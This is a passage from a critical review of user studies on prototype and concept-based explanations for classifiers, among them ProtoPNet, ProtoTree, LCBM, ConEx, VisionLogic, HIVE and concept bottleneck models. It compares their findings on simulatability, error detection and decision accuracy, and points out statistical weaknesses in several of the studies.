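An earlier and much smaller study, *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022), showed people the prototypes without the photograph. Fifteen participants saw the prototypes that ProtoPNet or ProtoTree used for one of ten everyday ImageNet classes, such as snowmobiles, and named the class. They were right 98 per cent of the time with ProtoPNet and 55 per cent with ProtoTree, compared with 10 per cent expected from guessing.

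The participants then saw each prototype with its class and judged whether it helped identify that class. Only 27 per cent of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20 per cent of ProtoTree's counted as totally useful. This is compatible with the 98 per cent, because a participant needs only one clear picture out of ten to name the class. Two of ProtoPNet's snowmobile prototypes contained the whole vehicle, while three others showed background. A user who can guess "snowmobile" from these prototypes has learned little about how the network distinguishes snowmobiles from other things.

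Participants also judged whether prototypes were redundant, but Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found the answers ambiguous. People might have marked a prototype as non-redundant because it showed something new or because it showed nothing they recognised. A test with artificial images showed redundancy more clearly. Each class consisted of two shapes that appeared in no other class, and ProtoPNet had two prototypes per class. One shape was enough to identify a class, so its two prototypes turned out similar, although a person describing the class would have mentioned both shapes.

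ProtoTree came second in Davoodi and colleagues' ranking of prototypes but did badly here, mostly because the two studies asked different questions. Davoodi and colleagues' participants only had to judge whether a patch, such as part of a wing, was a good reason to say "bird". Here, participants had to guess the class from a set of pictures, and a wing patch is a poor clue to one class among many. The prototypes near ProtoTree's root also often come from a class other than the one the tree predicts. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues remark that the path to "snowmobile" looked more like the path to "airplane" until its last prototype, which contained snow. Guessing the class is therefore harder with a tree than with ProtoPNet, whose prototypes each belong to a class.

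Both studies tested networks from 2022 or earlier. Neither included PIP-Net or the prototypes on frozen foundation models, so they can't show whether those are easier to read. The consistency measurements on frozen networks give some reason to hope they are. But ProtoTree scored 90 per cent for prototypes and 35 per cent for matches, which suggests that a clearer prototype doesn't guarantee a clearer comparison, so a newer network would have to do well on both.

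### Concepts learned without labels

De Santis and colleagues tested whether people can understand concepts that a model learns on its own. Their Learnable Concept-Based Model (LCBM) is a concept bottleneck model that needs neither concept labels nor a language model to suggest concepts. It describes each concept in an image with a list of 128 numbers and compares that list with a learned reference for the concept. The closer the list is to the reference, the higher the probability that the concept is present.

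LCBM is trained to predict the label and to rebuild the image from its concepts. A third training term limits how often each concept appears. LCBM applies this term to the average over a batch, so a concept that should be present in 20 per cent of images can have a probability of 1 in one image and 0 in four others. If the term applied to each image separately, the model could satisfy it by giving the concept a probability of 0.2 in every image, and the user could not see which images contain the concept.

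LCBM's class score is a weighted sum of the concepts that are present. The weights change from image to image because the model calculates each one from the concept's 128 numbers. For one photograph of a dark-eyed junco, "eyes and beak" might have a weight of 2, "wings" 1.5 and "tree trunk" 0.2, for a total of 3.7. For the next photograph, "wings" might have a weight of 0.5. Using 128 numbers makes the model more accurate than those that pass on a single number per concept, but it also means that a user can read "wings" correctly without knowing what else the numbers encode about the bird, a problem similar to leakage. In De Santis and colleagues' own results on CUB with a ResNet-18, LCBM scores 60.5 per cent and an ordinary network 68.0, although they write that LCBM always comes within one or two points of the ordinary network.

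In the user study, 72 people each answered 18 questions, half about LCBM and half about BotCL, an earlier model that also learns concepts without labels. They looked for intruders, chose an image that completed a set of four, and named concepts in one or two words. "None" counted as a wrong answer in the first two tasks. The completion task is probably the harder test of understanding, because the wrong options come from other concepts in the same model and participants have to work out what the four images share.

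LCBM beat BotCL by up to 25 per cent at finding the intruder and up to 64 per cent at completing the set, and the similarity of the names was up to 0.35 higher. De Santis and colleagues report all three figures as maximums, so the typical advantage may be much smaller. The result is still plausible, since LCBM's concepts also matched existing labels better. On CUB, their average F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 0.55, compared with 0.34 to 0.37 for the two versions of BotCL.

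Some of LCBM's concepts are easy to name but unwelcome. One groups photographs with a white background, and the model used it, together with a concept for rats' heads, to recognise a rodent. The white-background concept would succeed in a naming task, and it would help an auditor by exposing a shortcut, but someone who wants to know what distinguishes a rodent would learn little from it.

### Matching a region to a named concept

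*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) takes its concepts from language instead. For each class of a trained classifier, GPT-4o lists visible attributes, such as "floppy ears", and a segmentation model outlines them in photographs. *ConEx* keeps an attribute if it appears in at least 15 per cent of the class's images and if the kept attributes cover enough of the object. It then computes a concept activation vector from average activations, much as FastCAV does, but uses the outlined regions rather than whole images.

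To explain a prediction, ConEx maps where each concept appears and multiplies this map by a heatmap of what contributed to the class score, so only regions that score high on both remain bright. It then hides the concept's region and measures the relative drop in the class probability. If hiding the ears lowers the probability of "golden retriever" from 0.8 to 0.6, the ears get a weight of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The final heatmap is the weighted sum of the concept maps. The maps work only for convolutional networks, because vision transformers mix information from the whole image early on.

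A study with 58 participants compared ConEx with ACE and MCD on five ImageNet classes. Participants matched a highlighted region to concepts from the same class and described the concepts they recognised, as in Grobrügge and colleagues' study of HU-MCD.

| Measure | ConEx | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 72.1% | 58.5% | 34.3% |
| Concepts recognised | 70.5% | 49.5% | 62.3% |
| Similarity of descriptions, same concept | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
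| Similarity of descriptions, different concepts | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

The last two rows deal with vague names. People's descriptions should be more similar for the same concept than for different concepts. The gap in similarity is 0.24 for ConEx, 0.07 for ACE and 0.08 for MCD, so people told ConEx's concepts apart better, as well as recognising more of them.

ConEx's 72.1 per cent and HU-MCD's 70.2 come from different studies, so they don't show that ConEx is easier to read. ACE scored 42.9 per cent in the HU-MCD study and 58.5 in the ConEx study, although the tasks were nearly the same. The choice of classes, images and participants can evidently change scores by more than the two points between ConEx and HU-MCD. The significance tests in the ConEx study also look odd, because Elisha and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for the 14-point gap between ConEx and ACE but 0.028 for the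 24-point gap between ACE and MCD. That is possible if individual results varied far more in the second comparison, but they don't explain it.

The participants also rated ConEx's concept sets for ten classes on a 10-point scale. The averages were 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for how well the concepts matched the class. Nobody rated another method's sets, so these scores have no baseline. They may also reflect what GPT-4o has learned about the classes more than what the classifier has learned. A list such as "floppy ears, black nose, wavy fur" fits golden retrievers well whether or not the classifier uses those features.

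### Precise, too general or wrong

In most of these studies, concepts score better when their images all show the same thing. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025) questions whether that is always desirable. A system that warns train drivers has to recognise danger in scenes that look different, such as children playing football beside the track or one person walking along it. If its concept for "danger" includes people standing, walking and crouching on the rails, the variety may be good, because the system has learned what the scenes have in common. Müller tested whether people see such variety as a good sign.

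The 33 participants came from a German university's participant pool. They believed they were evaluating an AI system, but Müller had prepared all the outputs by hand to control what was wrong with each one. In each of 60 trials, participants saw a photograph of people near a railway with the verdict "dangerous" or "not dangerous", and said whether they agreed. They then saw a heatmap and a concept made up of five snippets from other photographs. They rated how well the AI had performed from 0 to 100, named the concept and explained their rating.

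The table lists the five types of concept, with the average ratings for each and what the snippets contained if the photograph showed someone walking on the tracks. The last column covers only trials in which the AI answered "not dangerous" but the participant thought there was a danger.

| Concept | Snippets | All trials | Missed danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 | 33.1 |
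| Generalisation | People on tracks, doing various things | 54.8 | 25.7 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 | 33.1 |
| Wrong relation | People walking in various places | 39.9 | 23.0 |
| Irrelevant | People in similar clothes | 31.9 | 14.4 |

Participants rated generalisations lower than precise concepts, and about the same as concepts that got the action wrong every time. Müller had expected generalisations to score as high as precise concepts and higher than wrong actions. Participants reacted much more strongly when the snippets lost the person's position relative to the tracks, the feature that makes the scene dangerous.

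The names participants gave the concepts fit this pattern. For every concept type except the irrelevant one, between 87 and 96 per cent of names mentioned the relation to the tracks. Actions appeared in 56 per cent of names for precise concepts but only 35 per cent for wrong actions. Some participants almost never mentioned an action and wrote "person on tracks" each time. Participants may therefore have rated generalisations and wrong actions equally because they missed the difference, or because they saw it and thought it unimportant. The names suggest that both happened, in proportions that varied by participant.

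The first lesson for a safety review is that people are fairly good at noticing errors in the feature they already consider decisive, but less reliable at noticing errors that seem secondary. Mistaking walking for standing is harmless if the person is on the rails either way, but it could matter a lot if the person is a metre away and walking towards the rails. A reviewer who summarises both concepts as "person near tracks" would miss the mistake.

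The second lesson is that participants' ratings depended more on whether they agreed with the AI's decision than on its reasoning. When they agreed that a scene was dangerous, they gave the AI 44.3 points on average even if its concept showed only similar clothing. When they thought it had missed a danger, they gave it an average of 33.1 even if its concept was precise. But a decision can be right for the wrong reasons, and a system that detects danger by clothing will fail as soon as the clothes change. In the missed-danger trials, only irrelevant concepts scored significantly lower than the rest, while concepts that showed the wrong relation to the tracks did not. Each participant contributed at most six such trials per concept type, so the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

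A review that collects one overall score would mix these judgments, as did the participants' explanations, which referred to the verdict in 74 per cent of trials and to the concept in 88 per cent. A safer review would have reviewers judge the concept before they learn the verdict, and would ask separately about the action and the position. Reviewers would also need to know in advance that varied snippets can be a strength. Otherwise, a developer who tunes a system for high ratings may produce concepts that look tidy but cover only scenes the system has already encountered.

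Railway professionals might spot more than Müller's participants did, but they might not agree with each other. Müller cites earlier work in which expert train drivers differed widely on whether a scene was dangerous and why.

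## Can people predict the model and spot its errors?

Someone who can name a model's concepts may still be unable to predict its output for the next image. Simulatability tests directly measure how well people can predict a model's outputs. In other tests, participants try to tell a model's correct predictions from its mistakes.

### Explanations in training, none in the test

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) sets out a protocol for image classifiers with two possible labels. Participants first see five photographs, each with the network's prediction and an explanation. They then predict the network's output for seven new photographs without explanations, though they can look back at the training examples. They go through this cycle three times. A comparison group gets the same photographs and predictions without explanations.

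The test has to leave out the explanations because they can reveal the network's answer. Suppose a heatmap method put a red dot in the left corner whenever the network answered "husky" and in the right corner whenever it answered "wolf". Anyone who noticed the pattern could predict the network's answers perfectly without learning how the network works. Prototypes can also reveal the answer, as in Davoodi and colleagues' guessing task, where counting class numbers was enough to guess it.

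Participants can also predict a mostly accurate network just by recognising the animal. In two of their three tasks, Colin and colleagues therefore chose photographs so that the network was wrong on half of them. The score for an explanation method is

utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

averaged over the three cycles. A utility of 1 means that the explanations made no difference.

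Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed data from about 240 of them for each task. They tested six kinds of heatmap and a control that marked whatever stood out in the photograph, without using the network.

In the first task, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, and participants had to discover this bias. Those who trained with Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, predicted 82.5 per cent of the network's outputs, compared with 61.6 per cent for those without explanations, which gives a utility of 1.34. Two other heatmaps also helped significantly. In the second task, the network sorted leaves from two plant families that lay people can't tell apart by shape. Three heatmaps helped significantly, with utilities between 1.11 and 1.13. The third task used a network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.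 None of the heatmaps helped, and the best had a utility of 1.00.

Low faithfulness doesn't seem to explain the failure on foxes. Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness by deleting the highlighted pixels, and found no sign that more faithful heatmaps were more useful. If anything, the relationship was slightly negative. They favor an explanation based on a common criticism of heatmaps, that they show where the evidence is but not what it is. The location is enough when a network relies on snow, but not when it relies on the shape of a fox's ears. Consistent with this, heatmaps were less useful when the regions they highlighted looked similar in both classes. But this pattern comes from only three tasks, which differed in many other ways.

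### Concepts on the same protocol

Concept explanations are meant to show what a model sees in an image, which heatmaps leave out. Fel and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the heatmap study, tested CRAFT with the same protocol and reported significant improvements in two of the three tasks. But in an earlier study that Colin and colleagues cite, participants tried to identify the features that biased a model trained on artificial images, and neither concept nor counterfactual explanations improved their accuracy.

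Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared their method, VisionLogic, with ACE and CRAFT. VisionLogic explains a prediction using the features that enter the network's last layer. It ranks them by how much each adds to the predicted class's score, then keeps the fewest top-ranked features that reproduce the prediction. Suppose three features add 5, 3 and 1 to the score for "fox", and 6, 0 and 0 to the score for "wolf". The first feature alone would put "wolf" ahead by 6 to 5, but adding the second puts "fox" ahead by 8 to 6, so VisionLogic keeps those two.

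It then looks for the part of the image behind each feature. It treats a feature as "on" when its activation is above a threshold, which is the lowest activation at which the feature was among those kept in training images of the class. (Negative activations work the same way in reverse.) It blurs a region that a heatmap suggests and, if the feature doesn't switch off, tries larger regions. A region that passes has been shown to affect the feature, which ACE's clusters of similar segments do not guarantee. But blurring makes the image unusual, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that this may itself switch the feature off.

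Their study recruited participants on Prolific, another online platform, and 465 passed the screening. It used an otter-and-beaver task in place of the one with leaf photographs, which were no longer available. The table shows average accuracy without explanations and the utility of each method.

| Task | Accuracy without explanations | ACE | CRAFT | VisionLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 68.2% | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1.25 |
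| Otter or beaver | 89.0% | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 85.7% | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

VisionLogic did significantly better than ACE and CRAFT in the first two tasks, but it was significantly better than no explanation only in the task with huskies and wolves. The task with otters and beavers left little room to show a benefit, because even perfect predictions would have given a utility of only 1.12. Only 18 people in that task saw VisionLogic's explanations. The differences in the fox task were not significant.

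This fox task was also much easier than the one in the heatmap study, where people without explanations averaged 59.9 per cent. Participants here could probably rely more on what they knew about foxes, so this task was a weaker test of whether they understood the network's failures.

CRAFT's poor result is hard to reconcile with Fel and colleagues' findings, though the presentation may partly explain it. CRAFT normally illustrates a concept with a set of typical crops, but Geng and colleagues showed all three methods' concepts as boxes on the training images to make the comparison fair. Boxes mainly show where the evidence is, which may be why VisionLogic, like Grad-CAM, helped most with the background bias and didn't help with foxes. In both studies, the method that did well was the researchers' own, so an independent comparison using each method's full display would be valuable.

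### Predicting a model of census records

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested prototypes on tabular data as well as text. Their tabular model used the Adult Income census data, and their text model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. They tested four methods and a combination of all four:

- LIME approximates the model near one input by a short list of weighted features.
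- Anchor finds a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the prediction almost always stays the same.
- The decision-boundary method shows a series of small edits that ends in a different prediction.
- The prototype method shows the most similar prototype and up to six features that contributed to the match.

The prototype explanations come from a network that is interpretable by design. It compares a whole review or table row with its prototypes and converts each squared distance d² into a similarity of exp(−d²). A class's score is the highest similarity among its prototypes. For example, if a class has prototypes at d² = 0.1 and d² = 4, their similarities are 0.90 and 0.02, so the class scores 0.90. One exemplar is therefore enough to explain the score, whereas ProtoPNet adds up many matches. On the census data, this network was 81.9 per cent accurate, compared with 83.5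 per cent for the ordinary network.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case with the model's prediction and predicted its output for an altered version. In the second round they also saw an explanation, but only of the original prediction, so it couldn't directly reveal the answer. Both tests contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions, and half of the alterations changed the model's output.

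Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics and excluded three. Ten people took a second test with a different method and type of data, which made 39 tests and 2,166 responses. The table shows accuracy before the explanations and the change afterwards, in percentage points. The columns for tabular data and text combine both tests, and the other two combine both types of data.

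| | Tables | Text | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 70.7% | 62.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision boundary | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| All four combined | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes, LIME's on tables and the prototypes' in the counterfactual test, are statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 comparisons, on average. The estimates are also imprecise. For example, the prototypes' effect on tables could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 12.

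Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them next to the case they are judging. That would fit the contrast between the two tests, because in the forward test people had to remember what they had learned from the examples, and some said this was difficult. Hase and Bansal also report that prototypes did well in the counterfactual test on both types of data. But the overall gain on tabular data was only 1.7 points, so a large gain in the counterfactual test would imply a loss in the forward test.

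Colin and colleagues object that everyone made their first predictions without explanations and their second with them, so practice could account for some of the improvement. Practice can't have had much effect in the forward test, where three of the five changes are negative. In the counterfactual test, however, accuracy rose with every method, by an average of 5.2 points for the four methods besides prototypes. If practice caused most of that rise, the prototypes themselves would have added closer to 4 points than to 9.5.

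A prototype explanation may not show which similarities matter. For one film review that the model had classified as positive, participants had to decide whether replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", along with two other changes, would alter the prediction. The prototype explanation showed another positive review but listed no important words. After seeing explanations from the various methods, only 7 of 13 people correctly answered that the prediction would change.

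Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. These ratings were a poor guide to whether an explanation helped. On tables, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points, and the range for text was similar. LIME had both the highest rating and the largest gain on tables, but the combined explanations had the second-highest average rating, 5.10, and accuracy barely changed with them.

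### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies on Mechanical Turk with 50 people each. They tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree alongside two heatmap methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small regions of the image. Participants could see the explanations while they answered, unlike in Colin and colleagues' protocol. They didn't see the class names, so they couldn't rely on knowing the birds.

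In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they chose among four predictions, each with an explanation, so guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time. The table shows the results on CUB. The last column covers only photographs that the network classified correctly.

| Explanation | Accepted when correct | Accepted when wrong | Right choice out of four |
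|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with all four methods. With ProtoTree, they accepted wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones, so its explanations barely helped them spot errors. The difference was largest with ProtoPNet, where they accepted correct predictions nearly 20 points more often than wrong ones.

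Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance rates to confirmation bias, a tendency to see the explanation as support for the prediction. That is plausible, but they had no comparison group without explanations. They left it out because people with neither class names nor explanations would have had nothing to judge by. The results therefore show that explanations often failed to expose errors, but not that people would have accepted fewer errors without them.

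The distinction task provides little evidence about whether prototypes expose errors, because the prototype versions used only photographs that the networks had classified correctly. Participants could therefore succeed by identifying the class the network had predicted. The results for Grad-CAM suggest that this matters. When the network was wrong, participants picked the correct class only 26.4 per cent of the time, but when asked for the network's prediction, they were right 53.6 per cent of the time.

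Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the matching part of the photograph. For ProtoTree, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with the network's similarity scores. ProtoPNet's result is less clear. Its scores can't be compared between photographs, so Kim and colleagues used rankings and found no significant relationship. But the reported p-values are consistent with a calculation that used only ten ranks, one for each prototype, which could detect only a very strong relationship. In the agreement task, the correlation of −0.52 suggests that people and the network tended to agree, since a lower rank number means a better match.

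### What the simplified explanations leave out

ProtoPNet's full explanation for one class contains ten prototypes with their source photographs, heatmaps, similarity scores and weights. After pilot studies, Kim and colleagues removed most of the technical detail from the prototype networks' explanations and showed participants mainly the pairs of matching patches. Even so, the ProtoPNet studies took 13.6 minutes on average, about twice as long as the Grad-CAM ones.

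The study changed ProtoTree's explanation even more. Pilot participants found the tree's full paths overwhelming, so the distinction task showed the network's decisions up to the last two nodes and left those two to the participants. They decided whether the prototype at each node was present in the photograph, and their two yes-or-no answers led to one of four classes. They reached the right class 33.8 per cent of the time. If the two decisions were independent and equally difficult, participants made each one correctly about 58 per cent of the time. At that rate, they would almost never reach the right class after eight or nine decisions in a row.

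Participants seem to have scored low because they had difficulty judging whether a prototype was present. Unfamiliarity with decision trees doesn't explain the score, because they answered 86.5 per cent of questions about a simple practice tree correctly.

Colin and colleagues object that simplifying some methods makes the comparison unfair, because complexity itself makes an explanation less useful. By that argument, the full prototype explanations would probably do worse. But the simplification could also have hurt ProtoPNet. Its full explanation includes the scores and weights, which a participant could add up to find the network's choice without looking at the birds. That would raise accuracy in the distinction task but wouldn't help anyone recognise a wrong prediction. The figures of 54.5 and 33.8 per cent are best read as measuring how informative the pictures were to lay people. A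 bird expert might learn more from the pictures.

Participants valued the explanations even though the explanations had often failed to reveal errors. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses.

### Several patches for one prototype

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, blame part of the problem on showing a single patch for each prototype, which leaves its meaning ambiguous. Their modification, ProtoConcepts, turns a prototype from a point in the space of activations into a ball that can contain many training patches. For ProtoPNet, the similarity score becomes the smaller of

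log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)) and log((r + 1) / (r + ε))

where d² is the squared distance from the patch to the ball's centre and r sets the ball's size. With r = 0.1 and ε = 0.0001, every patch with d² up to 0.1 scores 2.40, while a patch at d² = 4 scores 0.22, as in the original. All patches inside the ball count equally, so the explanation can show any of them.

Training pulls several prototypes, rather than one, towards each photograph of their species, so that the balls come to contain training patches. A penalty on r keeps the balls small. The method no longer needs to replace each prototype with a real patch, and at the end it removes any ball that contains no training patches. Accuracy on CUB hardly changes. With one common network, it is 77.9 per cent, compared with 78.0 for ProtoPNet.

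Showing extra patches for a prototype can correct a natural misreading. For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet shows a patch with a red throat, and a viewer would conclude that the red matters. The patches in the corresponding ProtoConcepts ball include both red and grey throats, but they share a grey head and a white breast, so the prototype seems to represent something broader than the red throat.

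Ma and colleagues showed about 50 people ProtoConcepts' explanations for the two most probable classes of each of ten bird photographs and asked which class the model had predicted. A separate group of the same size did the task with ProtoPNet's explanations. Accuracy was 62.1 per cent with ProtoConcepts and 51.5 per cent with ProtoPNet. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to about one more correct answer in ten, and a different set of ten photographs might change it. ProtoPNet's score is not directly comparable with its 54.5 per cent in the HIVE study, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Choosing between the network's top two classes is difficult because they are often similar species. Ma and colleagues' participants saw the explanations while identifying the model's choice, and they did not have to judge whether that choice was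 correct. Extra patches therefore seem to make prototypes more informative, but it remains untested whether they help people predict the model on new photographs or notice its mistakes.

### Language models in place of participants

Human studies are less expensive than many researchers assume. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at $50, and a HIVE study of Grad-CAM cost $70. But comparing many methods, models and datasets quickly requires thousands of participants. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) replaced human participants with language models, mainly GPT-4o-mini, to compare concept explanations for text classifiers.

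The language model first receives a description of the task, which can include the most important concepts for each class. It then sees example texts with the classifier's predictions and the concepts behind them. Finally, it predicts the classifier's output for new texts without seeing explanations for them, as in Colin and colleagues' protocol. Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 combinations of settings for about $7. Non-negative matrix factorisation, the technique that CRAFT uses to find concepts in images, ranked best overall.

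Poché and colleagues present ConSim as a way to decide which human studies are worth running, not as a replacement for them. They cite earlier work in which results from language models correlated strongly with results from people. That agreement may not hold for long or complicated explanations, because a language model can process a prompt of 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) without the memory problems that Hase and Bansal's participants reported. ConSim also presents every concept in words, so it can't test whether a person would see what two image patches have in common.

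## Do people decide better with these explanations?

For a bank employee judging whether an applicant will repay, the model's label is only one piece of advice. Decision experiments measure how well people use such advice.

### Why two groups are not enough

To test whether an explanation helps people decide, an experiment needs a group that sees the model's label without the explanation, as well as a group that sees both and a group that sees neither. Suppose people name 70 per cent of birds correctly by themselves, and 80 per cent with the label and an explanation. The label alone might have raised accuracy to 80 per cent, in which case the explanation added nothing. If people with only the label would have scored 83 per cent, the explanation lowered accuracy.

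The model's own accuracy matters too. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lists eight experiments in which people became more accurate with the help of a model and its explanations. In one, participants judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 51.1 per cent of the time on their own and 74.6 per cent with the model's help. The model alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time, so they would have done better by copying its labels. When a model is that much more accurate than the people using it, any explanation that makes them follow its predictions more often will look like a success. Bansal and colleagues propose a better goal, complementary performance, where people and model together are more accurate than either alone, but none of the eight experiments achieved it.

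Bansal and colleagues ran experiments with 1,626 participants on three text tasks, using models about as accurate as the participants. The comparison group saw the model's label and confidence but no explanation. In every condition, people working with the model were more accurate than either alone, but adding explanations didn't improve accuracy significantly. Explanations often raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. This fits the confirmation bias that the HIVE researchers suspected but couldn't test without a comparison group. The explanations were highlighted words and written arguments, so the result may not hold for prototypes or concepts.

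Overall accuracy can hide such opposite effects, so researchers also measure reliance directly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, lists 13 studies that measured over-reliance (following wrong advice) but only 8 that measured under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). It also lists two measures that require participants to answer before they see the advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switched to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which they kept their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Someone who switches in 10 of the 20 cases where they should, and keeps their answer in 9 of the 12 where they should, scores 0.5 and 0.75. If participants see the advice from the start, researchers can only compare groups on the items that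 the model got wrong.

### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran two experiments with concept bottleneck models (CBMs). In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people classified photographs of sparrows as Le Conte's or Savannah. Each experiment had four groups. The first worked without support, and the second saw the model's label. The third saw the label and which of six concepts the model had detected. The fourth saw the same information and could also switch those concepts on or off to see how the label changed.

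Every participant classified ten items and got no feedback. The model classified eight of them correctly, so copying its labels would have given 80 per cent accuracy. The five most accurate people in each group won £5.

Bogani and colleagues chose tasks that differ in how familiar the material is and how clear the concepts are. Most people have seen fraudulent emails and few know these sparrows, but a striped chest is easy to see, while email concepts such as "time pressure" are open to interpretation. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they agreed on 90 per cent of the bird labels and 74 per cent of the email labels. The team used only photographs that showed every relevant body part, and checked the concept labels by hand instead of relying on CUB's species-level labels.

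| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On emails, all three groups with support did significantly better than the group without it and did not differ significantly from each other. On birds, both groups with concepts did significantly better than the group without support, but the label-only group did not.

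The bird result doesn't establish that concepts help more than the label, although it seems to favour them. Neither concept group differed significantly from the label-only group (p = 1 for fixed concepts and 0.637 for editable ones, after correction for six comparisons). The label-only group fell between the others, too close to both to be statistically distinguishable from either.

The explanations may still help. The reported estimate for editable concepts on birds is compatible with anything from slightly lower odds of a correct answer than with the label alone to about twice the odds. With around 86 people per group and ten answers each, the experiment could easily miss a gain of three or four points. But most of the improvement over unaided people came with the label, which accounts for five of the seven points on emails and six of the nine or ten on birds.

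The groups with concepts also scored two or three points above the 80 per cent that the model achieved alone. This would be complementary performance, but the margin is small, and Bogani and colleagues don't report a test against the model's accuracy.

### When the model is wrong

An explanation should be most useful when the model's label is wrong. On misclassified emails, people shown fixed concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people shown only the label. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.047), and each person judged only two such emails. People who could edit the concepts had the same information but didn't do significantly better than the label-only group.

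People without support did about as well on these emails as people with fixed concepts. A wrong label seems to have misled some participants who would otherwise have answered correctly, and the concepts seem to have prevented that. This is useful, but it doesn't mean the concepts taught anyone to recognise fraud.

The results for birds follow a different pattern. Bogani and colleagues report accuracy for the photographs that the model classified correctly. The other figures are estimates from the overall averages and could be off by four or five points because of rounding.

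| Support | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and editable concepts | 89% | 60% |

All three kinds of support helped significantly when the model was right. When it was wrong, all three groups did worse than people without support. None of these differences is significant after correction for 12 comparisons, although the one for fixed concepts comes close (p = 0.058). Fixed concepts therefore seem to have protected people from wrong labels on emails but not on birds. Lay people may find it easier to dispute "time pressure" in a familiar kind of message than a concept about an unfamiliar sparrow, even if the sparrow concept is more objective.

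### Who edits the concepts?

Participants mostly used the editing feature as its designers intended. In the bird task, they changed 33 per cent of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5 per cent of those it had got right. In the email task, the figures were 22 and 9 per cent. But about a third of the people who could edit concepts never did (30 of 86 in the bird task and 31 of 87 in the email task).

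When Bogani and colleagues excluded these 30 people from the bird results, accuracy with editable concepts rose from 83 to 86 per cent, which made it significantly higher than the label-only group's 79 per cent (p = 0.049). This result is the main support for their claim that CBMs can outperform a model that shows only its label.

The comparison is no longer fair, however. Random assignment made the four groups similar at the start, but participants chose whether to edit, and people who click on concepts may also look at the photographs more carefully. Based on the averages, the 30 non-editors scored only about 77 per cent. The label-only group presumably contained similar people, but nobody could identify and exclude them because that group had nothing to edit.

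Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but doubt that it explains the whole result, because the same exclusion didn't produce a comparable improvement on emails. Their regression weakens this reply, because the exclusion raised the estimated benefit of editable concepts in both experiments, though by less on emails. With editable concepts, the odds of a correct answer rose from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of unaided people on emails, and from 1.98 to 2.69 times on birds.

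The paper also attributes the improvement mainly to editors being misled less often by the model's errors, since they were right on 65 per cent of the misclassified birds, compared with 60 per cent for the whole group. But only two of the ten photographs were misclassified, so this difference adds just one point to average accuracy. On the other eight, accuracy rose from 89 to 91 per cent, which adds 1.6 points. The editors' advantage over the label-only group was also significant only when the model was right. The evidence that editing helps people catch errors is therefore weak, even if we ignore the self-selection.

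Comparing answers with and without edits has a similar weakness, because participants chose when to edit. On birds, they were right 88 per cent of the time when they had edited at least one concept and 79 per cent when they hadn't. Editing may have helped, or people may have edited mostly where a concept was clearly wrong and the bird was easy to identify. On emails, they were right 82 per cent of the time with an edit and 83 per cent without.

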